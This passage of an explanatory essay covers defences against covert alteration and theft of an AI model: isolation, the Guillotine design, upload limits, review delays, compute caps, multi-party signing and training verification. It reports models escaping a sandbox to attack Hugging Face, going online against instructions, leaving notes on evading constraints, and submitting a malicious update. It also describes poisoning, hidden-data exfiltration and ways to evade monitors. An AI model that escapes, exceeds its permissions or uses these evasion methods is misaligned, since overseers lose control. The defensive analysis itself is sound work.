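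The invented company's equivalent of those USB drives is its training data. If the model learned from 20 trillion word fragments of about four characters each, the text takes up around 80 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives and is easy to carry in. But one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to check it. People can therefore review only what software flags. Thiergart and colleagues require screening and investment in better detectors, though they concede that the best detectors available are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

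This is reasonable, but it does almost nothing to block the cheapest route on the company's list. An attacker could publish 250 poisoned pages on the open web without ever approaching the building. Lamerton and Roger's monitor has not been shown to catch so little poison. The lowest share at which it was shown to work was nearly 20,000 times higher than the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

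Physical barriers don't stop insiders who are allowed into the building. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, the strictest of which involves interviews with the employee and people who know them. They leave open whether any private company can vet its staff well enough to guard against a foreign intelligence service without government help. Vetting also doesn't protect against orders from the company's own leaders. If the chief executive tells two cleared engineers to load a different model, the guards will let them in because they are authorized to enter.

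### What the invented company could isolate

The company has to bring in data to train its model, and its customers have to reach the finished model. The company could isolate the training, the stored weights or everything.

If a developer isolates only the training, staff carry in data and software, train the model on machines with no outside connection, and carry the finished weights to an ordinary data centre that serves customers. Nobody can then alter the model over the internet during training. Customers notice no difference, but researchers have to work on site and wait for every outside software package to clear screening. The serving machines stay exposed, so an intruder can still swap the weights there or edit the system prompt. The plan also breaks RAND's SL5 rules, which allow finished weights to leave the isolated network only inside a special device that never releases them.

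A company could isolate its stored weights and still serve customers over a network if it had a device that could run the model and answer questions but could not output the weights. Banks use similar sealed hardware to apply a secret key without revealing it, but RAND knew of no such device for model weights in 2024. The device RAND describes would also allow fine-tuning, which changes the model. If the hardware only prevented theft, an insider could use it to install a backdoor, so the company would also need to restrict who can write to it.

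The company can isolate stored weights much more cheaply by putting a copy of each approved version on a drive and locking the drive in a vault. This doesn't stop anybody from altering the copy that customers use, but it gives the company a clean version to restore from and compare against, provided the model was clean when it went into the vault. The company needs to buy only a few drives and a safe, so it has little reason not to do this.

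Isolating all the computers would close most remote routes to the model, but it would also end most of the company's business, because the firms that use the model to write code and deal with their own customers would mostly go elsewhere. Ministries could still send staff to terminals inside the facility, or use one-way links that carry questions in and answers out. A question can contain the trigger for a backdoor, so even this arrangement is safe only if the weights are sound. Keeping the software fixed would give people fewer chances to slip in a change, but the company couldn't quickly repair a flaw it discovered.

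The best choice is probably a mixture. The company could isolate training, keep approved copies in a vault, and run one small isolated site for the ministries' most sensitive work while everyone else uses the connected service. Isolating training is the expensive part, but it is also the most valuable, because an alteration made during training ends up in every copy, including those in the vault and at the ministries' site.

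### Models that got out of software isolation

A company that finds air gaps too expensive will be tempted to rely on software for isolation instead. When AI developers test or train a model that can write and run programs, they routinely put it in a sandbox, a software environment that should keep it away from other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped from a sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

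The boundary that failed was a software gateway meant to let models download the packages they needed and block the rest of the internet. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, which draws on a talk by two OpenAI researchers, reports that a model first reached the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's staff didn't notice anything wrong until more than a month later, when the models' activity crashed the gateway server. They wiped the server, repaired the flaws and resumed training. Within days the models had broken through again, and around that time they attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed and stopped the attack, but OpenAI took several more days to realise that its own models were responsible.

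Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had accessed the internet against instructions and published its benchmark results. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use. Understanding AI reports that Anthropic disclosed three past incidents in which its Claude models attacked other organisations' systems, and that Meta then admitted to a similar attack by one of its models.

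The Hugging Face case is good evidence against relying on a software filter to confine a capable model. The machines had a physical path to the internet because the models needed something from it, and repairing the known flaws protected OpenAI for only a few days. No air gap was in place, so the case doesn't show how well one would work. Understanding AI cautions that in many of the attacks the developer had switched off the models' usual restrictions on hacking, so the attacks may be weak evidence of how often ordinary models would try this.

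An escape differs from a covert alteration but involves similar access. OpenAI's agents gained wider permissions and moved through the company's network. A misaligned AI system might reach its successor's training data in the same way. Transformer cites a Reuters report that one internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to a real open-source software project. The test boundary failed to stop the update, but the project's owner read it and rejected it.

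### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) had already proposed much stronger isolation. It builds on the hypervisor, software that runs other programs in a confined space and controls their access to the hardware. Ordinarily, the hypervisor and these programs share processors and memory, and a carefully written program can extract information about the hypervisor from traces left in the shared parts. Guillotine would give the model and the hypervisor separate processor cores and separate memory, with no wiring that lets the model reach the hypervisor's side.

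To use the network or a disk, the model writes a request in a small shared area of memory. The hypervisor reads the request and either carries it out or rejects it. The hypervisor also stops the model from creating new program code while running. A separate detector checks for bad behaviour, and the system can respond by applying one of six levels of isolation.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
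| Standard | The model works normally, through the hypervisor |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts what goes in or out, or keeps extra logs |
| Severed | The model loses all outside contact, but investigators can examine its memory |
| Offline | Machinery cuts the power and disconnects the cables, reversibly |
| Decapitation | Machinery damages the cables, so that people have to replace them |
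| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the computers |

Seven administrators oversee the system. Three of them can order a stricter isolation level, but relaxing the level takes five votes. The detector can trigger a stricter level by itself but can never relax it. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the system goes offline.

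Mickens and colleagues presented this as a speculative design, since the dangerous models it was meant for didn't yet exist. The incidents of 2026 make a physical cut-off look more practical. Building it would still require new chips, and the plan covers models in use but not models in training.

Guillotine would help less against covert alteration than against escape. Mickens and colleagues do not specify how the detector would work, and a model that slants ministry briefings makes no suspicious requests for a hypervisor to refuse. The design also adds a route for covert alteration to the company's list, because the hypervisor can read and rewrite the model's memory and change its calculations partway through an answer. This power is meant for correcting harmful outputs, but a dishonest administrator could use it to produce slanted ones without touching the stored weights. The voting rules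 cover the isolation level, so the company would need a similar rule for these interventions. It might also reconsider whether three people should be able to order the destruction of the data centre.

### Who is allowed inside

A sealed facility can keep out anyone who might check on the people running it, as well as spies. This political objection has some support in the plans. RAND's rules from level 4 upwards bar third parties from the weights. Thiergart and colleagues let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a facility meets the standard. Nevo would admit only vetted people who are necessary for the site's operation, which arguably excludes outside inspectors. Each rule makes sense as a defense against a foreign intelligence service, but together they could give a few dozen people exclusive access to a very capable model and an official reason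 to refuse entry to outsiders.

There might be no customers to notice a change either. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research, which would earn more from using its model internally than from selling access. Users of X exposed Grok's altered prompt within hours because they could see its answers. If the only users are cleared staff and other AI systems, a change that serves the chief executive may have no outside witnesses. Transformer points out that researchers inside AI companies often work with versions of a model that lack the public version's restrictions. Under the government ownership that Nevo proposes, officials would hold this access instead, and it would be just as exclusive.

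The objection that isolation reduces accountability can be overstated. AI companies already keep outsiders away from their most capable internal models without physically isolating the computers, and leaving a facility open to hackers would not make the company more accountable. But isolation does reduce the number of possible witnesses, and it lets a company cite security rules when it would simply prefer not to let outsiders in.

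The usual reply is that builders can build in inspection from the start. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes data centres that let outsiders verify how they are configured and what they are running. The plan combines signed statements from the chips, tamper-evident security cameras open to third parties, and entry controls that outsiders can verify. Aarne, who also co-wrote *AI Integrity*, says much of the technology exists in pieces but needs more research and precise standards before any law or agreement could require it. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to inspect sites in person, as inspectors do under nuclear arms treaties, and to query the machines remotely through audit computers.

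Remote questioning is awkward for a site with no network connection. RAND's one-way link for logs offers an alternative, if it feeds an archive that the company doesn't control. The invented company's regulator could then see which model its staff loaded and when, without being able to send anything in. Inspectors on site would need vetting and escorts like other visitors, and they couldn't rely only on measuring equipment that the company lends them. However well engineered, cameras and logs can show that two cleared engineers loaded a new model at midnight, but not whether anyone entitled to approve it had done so.

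These measures are much easier to arrange before construction than afterwards. The SL5 Task Force starts with buildings and hardware because companies can't add them at short notice, and the same is true of an inspector's cameras and cables. Once the building is finished, a security officer will have good reason to refuse to let anyone drill through its walls to install them.

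## Limiting how fast data, changes and use can flow

A company that sells an AI model's answers over a network can't disconnect its systems entirely, but it can cap how much passes through in a given time. Engineers call this a rate limit. People use the term for four different measures, and a company that has one of them can easily assume it has the protection another provides.

| What the limit caps | Who can set it | What it mainly prevents |
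|---|---|---|
| Data leaving the machines that hold the weights | The company, or a regulator with equipment on the cable | Theft of the weights over the network |
| Data and changes entering | The company | Hasty changes, and whole new models sent in from outside |
| Traffic between groups of chips | Whoever designs the cluster, or an inspector who controls its switches | Retraining a model on machines meant only to run it |
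| Computation that one system or person may use | The company for its staff, governments for companies | One person or AI system acting on a huge scale |

### A terabyte out, a megabyte in

Suppose the invented company lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold its model. An intruder who controlled all of those machines would still need 100 days to send out the terabyte of weights. Separate network equipment counts the data, so the intruder can't lift the cap from a hacked server. The theft would take 20 months under the limit of 50 gigabytes a month that RAND allows at its highest security level.

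Greenblatt (2024) points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that upload limits work for model weights because the weights are so large. Emails and source code are small enough to get out under almost any cap that lets a business function, but such a cap can stop a terabyte of weights.

The cap has to cover the whole site. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If the company allowed every server its own 10 gigabytes a day, the attacker could leak the full terabyte in under 15 minutes. An attacker could also compress the weights before sending them. *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* (Brown and Mazeika) estimates that this could make them up to 16 times smaller with little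 loss of quality, which would cut the time needed to leak them from 100 days to about six. The invented model already stores each parameter in one byte, so it may not shrink that far, but 100 days is still optimistic.

Attacks through incoming data can involve much less data. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment total about 1.2 megabytes.

| What passes | Size | Time at 10 gigabytes a day |
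|---|---|---|
| The complete weights | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| A file of small changes to the weights | 1 gigabyte | About 2.4 hours |
| 250 poisoned documents | 1.2 megabytes | About 10 seconds |
| A system prompt of 10,000 characters | 10 kilobytes | Under a tenth of a second |

The company could not keep to this inbound limit anyway, because its 80 terabytes of training text would take almost 22 years to arrive. Any limit high enough for training would let 250 documents through with almost no delay.

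An inbound limit slows one attack, replacing the weights with a model trained elsewhere, because an intruder would need another 100 days to send that model in. But the intruder could send only the differences between the two models, or use the company's own chips to retrain the copy already there.

Slowing theft gives a model's integrity some protection, because an attacker who wants to alter a stolen copy and send back the changes must wait months longer. It does not delay an attacker who doesn't need a copy, such as an employee with permission to edit the system prompt.

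### When the answers outweigh the model

Ten gigabytes a day is also too little for a large service. If the invented company's customers receive a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, the text alone takes up about four terabytes, four times the size of the weights. A later post on Greenblatt's idea, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, explains that a company can't set its cap below what it has to send its customers. With a cap of four terabytes a day, an intruder who used the whole allowance could take the weights in six hours.

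In practice the allowance is even bigger. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that services which display an answer word by word wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. A trillion tokens then become about 200 terabytes of traffic, and under a cap that allows this much, someone could copy out the weights in about seven minutes. The company can avoid most of this increase by adding the packaging after the point where it applies the cap.

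Greenblatt doubts that a thief could use most of the allowance, because customers would notice if their answers turned into gibberish. A thief would have to hide the data in answers that still read well, which leaves much less room for it. But even 1% of four terabytes a day would be enough to copy out the weights in 25 days.

Greenblatt's main remedy is to compress the answers. The company puts a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, on each side of the boundary. Both copies predict the next token, and the powerful model sends a correction only when the prediction is wrong. In a small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger, this brought the traffic below one bit per token. At one bit per token, the hypothetical service would send out 125 gigabytes a day and the theft would take eight days. Greenblatt hopes for a tenth of a bit, at which the theft would take 80 days, but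 he thinks this is unlikely without further measures, such as training the powerful model to be more predictable.

In 2024 he estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and stressed that he was not a security expert. He later became less hopeful because developers had started to favour smaller models, which are quicker to steal. He also concedes that an intruder might run the model where it is instead of stealing it. This is the more serious gap for covert alteration, since an intruder who can run the model there can probably also change it.

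### Checking the answers

Rinberg and colleagues instead try to detect data hidden in the answers. A thief who controls the serving software can encode data in the model's choice of words, for instance by writing "big" for a zero and "large" for a one, and the answer would still read normally. A model gives each possible next token a probability and picks one partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so a second computer with the same weights, text and seed should nearly always pick the same token.

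In this scheme, the company logs every answer with the random seed used to generate it, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can check all the tokens at once. The results may not match exactly, since chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could have differed without any tampering, and the thief has to hide data among those.

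Rinberg and colleagues tested open models of up to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For the largest, they calculate that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information without detection, which makes theft more than 200 times slower. In their example, stealing a terabyte takes over 200 days instead of about a day. For the invented service, theft would take 50 days instead of six hours.

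The claimed gain depends on how many false alarms the company can tolerate, and the paper is inconsistent about the rate. Its abstract gives a rate below one in 100, but its list of contributions gives one in 10,000. If the rate applies to each token, a trillion tokens a day could produce from 100 million to 10 billion false alarms. Nobody can investigate that many one by one, so the company has to combine them, and Rinberg and colleagues deliberately don't specify how.

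Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest method, which was to raise an alarm at the first token that the rule classed as dangerous. It raised false alarms on nearly all harmless traffic and missed one basic attack entirely. A test that added up weak evidence across many answers caught the same attack within a couple of dozen answers and raised no false alarms. On some models, however, a thief who knew the seeds and leaked very slowly went undetected for all 250 answers in the trial. At a leak of 0.03 bits per token, the hypothetical service would lose its terabyte of weights in about nine months. That is slow enough to be tolerable for weights, but a password would leak almost immediately at the same rate.

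The check also needs a trusted server, a log that nobody can rewrite, and a secret choice of which answers to recompute. These assumptions are reasonable when the thief is a hacker who has broken into the serving machines, but much less so when the suspect is the chief executive, who employs the people running all three. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that data can't leave by other means, such as the exact timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway that would even out the timing and overwrite the parts of each message's packaging where someone could hide data. They haven't built it yet, but they think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

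Recomputing answers on a trusted server would expose a swapped model as well as a leak, so it might also be a way to prove which model is running. It would not expose a backdoor in the approved weights, because the trusted server would run the same weights and give the same corrupt answer.

The company can't check incoming data in the same way. It can work out what its model should have answered, but not what a customer should have asked or what a web page should have contained. Cankaya and colleagues therefore don't try to limit hidden messages in customers' requests.

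### Anthropic's controls

Anthropic, where one of Rinberg's co-authors works, introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments where the weights are. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to become so low that getting the weights out unnoticed would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems.

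This is a statement of intent. The report gives no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't do the calculation that gave 100 days for the invented company. Anthropic also did not design the wider set of protections to stop two of the actors who matter most for covert alteration: states that specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

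Anthropic reports that limiting outgoing data improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. This benefit doesn't depend on the size of the cap. The invented company would gain from examining its incoming data in the same way. It can't limit that data enough to deny an attacker 1.2 megabytes, but it could at least list every channel through which text, software and weights arrive.

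### Making changes wait

It makes more sense to limit incoming changes by number than by size in bytes. A company might allow one new version of the model a week and one edit to the system prompt a day, and require a waiting period before each takes effect. When an engineer submits a change, the system records its hash and shows the change to reviewers. If nobody objects by the end of the waiting period, the system confirms that the hash still matches and applies the change.

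In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review and altered Grok's prompt. A day's wait before changes took effect would have given any colleague a full working day to read the new prompt, but only if the serving software had blocked prompts that hadn't been queued for 24 hours.

Waiting is much less useful for weights, because reviewers can't read them. A week's delay helps only if testers use it to look for a backdoor. Otherwise, it just postpones the backdoor by a week. Poisoned web pages that entered the training data months ago have already been there longer than such a delay would last.

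The main drawback of slowing changes is that it also delays security repairs. If attackers are already using a flaw in the serving software, each day the repair waits in the queue gives them another day of access. The harm depends on who knows about the flaw. If only the company's own staff have found it, a few days probably make little difference, since the estimate that RAND cites suggests that outsiders often take years to find the same flaw. Once the flaw is public, a delay of a few days could be disastrous.

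Filters that block dangerous requests fall in between. Anthropic aims to strengthen them within days to weeks of learning about a new jailbreak. A two-day wait would fit that schedule, but a two-week wait could double the response time.

Setting a different waiting period for each layer would ease the conflict. The company could hold new weights and changes to the model spec for weeks, prompt edits for a day and filter updates for a few hours. It should be able to switch the model off immediately, or return immediately to a version that has already been through the queue, as long as that version has no known flaw. Otherwise an attacker could bring back an old vulnerability by rolling back to a version that contains it.

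Some repairs will still be too urgent to wait, and an attacker will want to use whatever route the company creates for them. A dishonest engineer would call the alteration a security patch. The company could make emergency changes expire after, say, three days unless the ordinary review confirms them. The attacker's alteration would then last three days instead of nine months. Changing the waiting period cannot settle who may declare an emergency, which is a question about approval.

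### Links between chips

Developers train large models on many groups of chips at once. Each group processes different text and calculates a small correction to every weight in the model. The groups then combine their corrections before starting the next round. For the invented model, with one byte per correction, each group must send and receive about a terabyte every round.

Answering questions doesn't require such an exchange between groups of chips if each group holds a complete copy of the model. One group can answer a ministry while another helps a programmer. The chips within a group still need fast links because they share the work on each answer.

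A cap on the traffic between groups therefore slows training much more than use. At one gigabyte a second, a single round of corrections would take the invented company about 17 minutes. If each round covered 20 million tokens, training on 20 trillion would take a million rounds and more than 30 years. Customers using the finished model would not notice the cap. A company that trains its models at an isolated site could put this cap on its serving machines, so that an intruder could not use them to train a new model from scratch.

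Whoever designs the cluster can set the limit by installing slow cables or configuring the switches that connect the groups. Cables are safer because an administrator can reconfigure a switch overnight. An outside inspector could also set the limit. Cankaya and colleagues, who are interested in verifying international agreements, mention earlier work by Scher and Thiergart on network equipment that enforces limits that distinguish between kinds of work.

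But a covert alteration needs far less than training from scratch. The models in Lamerton and Roger's dilution tests saw about 48,000 poisoned examples, counting repeats. If an attacker trained the invented model on that many in 100 rounds, the capped links would delay the job by little more than a day. An attacker who trained a small set of additional weights inside a single group would not use the capped links at all. Swapping the model would also be quick, because a one-terabyte replacement loads over the same link in 17 minutes. Limits on links are a reasonable way to check a promise not to train large new models, but they are weak protection for the model already on the machines.

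### Caps on computation

Anthony Aguirre proposes caps on computation in Keep The Future Human, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The essay's *Appendixes* (2025) give example limits of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. Aguirre wants to keep anyone from building AI systems that people can't control, a broader aim than preventing covert alteration.

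The limit on running a model applies to what Aguirre calls the inference compute rate. This is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a single model answering steadily, it is roughly the total speed of the computers the model runs on.

Enforcement would start with the US government asking companies to stop any training run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would have to register training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. Chip makers would have to build in a control for any cluster with fast links that can perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. Such a cluster would report its usage to a remote "governor" and need the governor's regular permission to continue. Later, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would agree the limits with member states. It could lower them as algorithms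 improved, or raise them if developers showed that this was safe.

These caps would do little to stop anyone from altering the invented model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Training on the 48,000 poisoned examples, at 1,000 tokens each, would therefore take about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. A cluster running at Aguirre's limit could perform these in three seconds.

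A cap can restrict how someone uses the altered model afterwards. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the same cluster could produce 50 million tokens a second, equal to the output of a million AI workers if each writes 50 tokens a second. The invented company's whole service averages fewer than 12 million tokens a second, so it would probably fit under the limit, although reading customers' questions would add to the total. But a chief executive could turn the entire cluster over to one private project without exceeding the limit, because Aguirre's caps apply to systems and clusters, not to people.

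The company would have to limit how much AI work one person may direct, at least at first. Each employee, including the chief executive, could have an account with a fixed compute budget, and bigger jobs would need other people's agreement. With a ten-thousandth of the cluster, one person could run about 100 AI workers. That is plenty for most legitimate work but far too few to replace the company's staff in secret, the step that worries Forethought.

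Some critics will object that caps throw away much of what makes AI useful. Aguirre replies in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that people can get nearly everything they want from narrower or less independent AI systems, and that companies would work on improving smaller models. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His answer is convincing for drafting briefings and sorting applications but less so for research that improves with scale, and he can't know in advance how much of the benefit requires systems that exceed the caps.

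Personal budgets have a narrower version of the same problem. Most employees would never notice them, but the engineers who train the models need thousands of chips for their work. These engineers are also among the people best placed to alter a model, so the company would be giving its largest budgets to some of the people it most needs to watch.

People can also evade limits by dividing the work. An executive who has used up one account can borrow a subordinate's, and a customer can open 50 under different names. Similarly, a hundred clusters at different sites, each running just below the speed that requires the governor's permission, would together reach Aguirre's limit for a single system. Slow connections between them would not matter if the job consisted of a million separate drafts or conversations. Aguirre's definition counts every computation that could have affected an output,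 wherever it took place. That is the right rule, but applying it requires knowing what the sites are sending each other, and usage reports alone would not give the governor that information.

The hardest problem is exemptions for the people in charge. The first steps in Aguirre's example are directed at companies, but the executive branch, which issues them, has its own computers. Rules for chip makers would also cover those computers if the government bought the same chips, but an official could easily add an exception for national security. Whoever operates the governor could also approve their own requests. If everyone else obeyed the cap, even a small exemption would be very valuable to its holder.

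Aguirre recognises that power could still become concentrated in a few companies or governments under his caps. He suggests publicly owned AI under democratic oversight, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Both might spread the benefits more widely, but neither determines who may lift a limit. The invented company has the same problem with its cap on outgoing data, which its chief executive could raise for a week on the pretext of moving to a new data centre. The company could adopt Guillotine's rule of requiring more votes to relax a restriction than to tighten one.

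## Requiring several people's approval and a record for every change

A vote protects a model only if the voters know exactly what they are approving and the company then runs exactly that. The invented company could arrange this in four steps:

1. Compute a hash of every checkpoint, dataset, system prompt and version of the model spec, and sign it.
2. Require several named people to approve each change.
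3. Write each approval to a log that nobody can rewrite.
4. Compare what is running with what those people approved, and refuse to run anything else.

The fourth step would have stopped the Grok prompt of May 2025, which bypassed xAI's review and so would have lacked the signatures.

### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a file of any size a 32-byte fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. People who have approved one copy of the weights can therefore check whether another copy is identical by comparing 32 bytes instead of a terabyte.

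A hash doesn't show who vouched for the file, and an intruder who replaces the weights may be able to replace the hash stored beside them. Digital signatures address both problems. Each signer has a private key that they keep secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact file.

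Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, avoids long-lived keys because they can be lost or stolen. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, Sigstore ties the signature to that identity, and a public log records it. Google's security blog describes a library that signs AI models this way, which Google worked on with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Google wants people to check the signature whenever a model changes hands, for instance when a developer builds it into an application or another team trains it further. Since everyone sees the same log, a company that signed a special version for one customer would leave a public trace.

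Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, and signing datasets is still a future goal. Signing a model does not remove a backdoor already in it. Because signatures are tied to logins, whoever runs the login system may be able to create signatures in someone else's name. The log would record the false signature, but someone would have to look for it there.

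### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the company gives keys to five people and requires three signatures for any change. Each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, which here includes being bribed, blackmailed or hacked. If one person held the only key and could approve changes alone, the arrangement would have a 10% chance of failing.

If a change needs approval from three of five holders, at least three must be corrupt for an illicit change to pass. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that a given three are corrupt and the other two are honest is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%. There are ten possible groups of three, which gives 0.81%, and the cases with four or five corrupt holders bring the total to 0.86%.

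Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates this risk, but then any one absence stops the work. If each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, all five are available only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time.

| Signatures required | Corrupt holders can force a change | Absences block a change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
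| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 10% figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds for other small probabilities. Requiring three of five holders to sign is better than relying on a single holder on both counts, so it is a sensible default. Corrupt holders can also block good changes by refusing to sign, which is another reason not to require all five.

### When the key holders share a boss

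These numbers assume that the holders act independently. Suppose instead that all five are employees who will sign whatever the chief executive tells them to, and that the chief executive also has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The arrangement then fails whenever the chief executive is corrupt and 0.86% of the rest of the time, for a total of 10.8%, which is slightly worse than the 10% for one independent person.

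Replacing two of the employees with outsiders leaves the risk unchanged, because the remaining three can still supply every signature. With two employees and three outsiders, a corrupt chief executive needs at least one corrupt outsider, and the total risk falls to 3.5%. With one employee and four outsiders, it is 1.3%. The company could instead keep three employees and two outsiders but require four signatures, which gives a risk of 1.9%, though absences would block 8% of changes. The risk falls only when the chief executive controls fewer signers than the number of signatures required.

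Outside approvers also have loyalties that could affect their decisions. An audit firm understands the work, but the company paying for the audit can replace the firm. A regulator is harder to dismiss but may take orders from a government that wants its own covert change. Customers have a strong motive to prevent slanted answers but may not be able to judge a technical change. A rival AI company could judge the change well but might want to block it to gain an advantage.

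A reasonable panel for the invented company would be two employees, a regulator, an auditor whom the company can't dismiss, and someone chosen by the private firms that use the model. The ministries shouldn't choose the fifth member, because the government would then have two keys. Each member should compute the hash on a separate machine. If all five read proposed changes on the same company dashboard, an intruder who alters it can deceive all of them at once.

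Anyone who can edit the list of key holders or the program that counts signatures can bypass the signature requirement, so changes to either must go through the same approval.

The holders also can't read a model's weights, so in practice they approve the evidence about those weights. Banerjee and Aarne want each record to state who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. An investigator could later compare the model with that record. The record would also show if a signer had approved a briefing model that was never tested for political bias.

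### A log that nobody can rewrite

In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits an earlier entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later entry, and the final hash would still be different. A ministry or regulator that recorded the company's latest hash each week could detect the change using a 32-byte hash, without seeing anything confidential.

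The chain shows whether someone has rewritten the log but doesn't prevent them from deleting it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once drives, which physically can't overwrite data, and copies in several places. At least one copy should go over RAND's one-way link to a place where the chief executive can't send an engineer to tamper with it.

A log also can't contain changes that nobody entered, so the serving software has to check every file against the log before loading it and recheck the running weights from time to time. Proving to the ministries that these checks happened is harder, because they receive only text and have to rely on some form of attestation. Forethought suspects that frontier AI companies don't yet reliably prevent someone from swapping out a widely used model. If it is right, widely used models lack the most basic of these checks.

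### Why training is harder to record

A finished checkpoint can be compared with its approved hash, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record might hold for each step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds. They expect storage to become a major bottleneck. Over a million steps, the invented company's weights alone would take up a million terabytes.

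Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would reduce storage to 1,000 terabytes. The company could also keep a hash for every step, which would need only 32 megabytes. But a hash can't show that the company reached a checkpoint honestly, so an auditor has to repeat some of the training.

Repeating a step often doesn't give exactly the same answer, because computers round numbers as they go. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. AI chips add many numbers in parallel, and different types of chip add them in different orders. Over a long training run, these tiny differences lead to different weights.

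### Replaying the training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for governments to verify how companies train large models. The company keeps a transcript of the data, settings and checkpoints. Its chips also record hashes of the weights in their memory at random moments, so that the company can't load a fake set just before a scheduled check. Inspectors then repeat a few stretches of training between checkpoints and check whether they get roughly the same weights. To keep the data secret, they do this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this on-chip recording was one to five years away.

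Spot checks work well against a company that lies about most of its training, but they would probably miss one small change. Suppose the invented company's transcript has 1,000 stretches and an engineer slipped extra data into one of them. An auditor who repeats ten stretches at random has a 1% chance of picking the altered one. All 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment would fit into a single training step, although nobody has shown that the attack works when they are all in one step. If the engineer spread them over ten stretches, the auditor would miss all ten about 90% of the time.

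Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that needs little enough compute to run on every stretch of training. They found that a model does unusually well on text it has just trained on and that this advantage fades. An auditor can therefore test each checkpoint on a sample of the data the company claims to have just used. The company must also derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that would lead to the same model.

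The main experiments used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. Sampling 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, and the tests detected invented checkpoints and skipped data. Undeclared extra data is harder to detect, because the auditor doesn't know what text to test for. Large additions caused suspicious jumps in the weights, so an auditor could find them by repeating that stretch of training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that small additions and planted backdoors would go undetected.

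Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own graded attempts, because nobody knows the training data in advance. That excludes much of post-training, where an insider might well prefer to plant a secret loyalty.

### Getting exactly the same weights

An attacker can hide a small change to training if an honest replay only has to come close to the original result. Requiring an exact match reveals even one extra training document, provided somebody repeats the step that used it. Later work has therefore concentrated on making training exactly reproducible.

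Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer calculate with extra digits and then round. When a result fell close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer recorded the direction, and the auditor rounded the same way. The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, both when training an image model with 23 million parameters and when further training a small GPT-2. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower.

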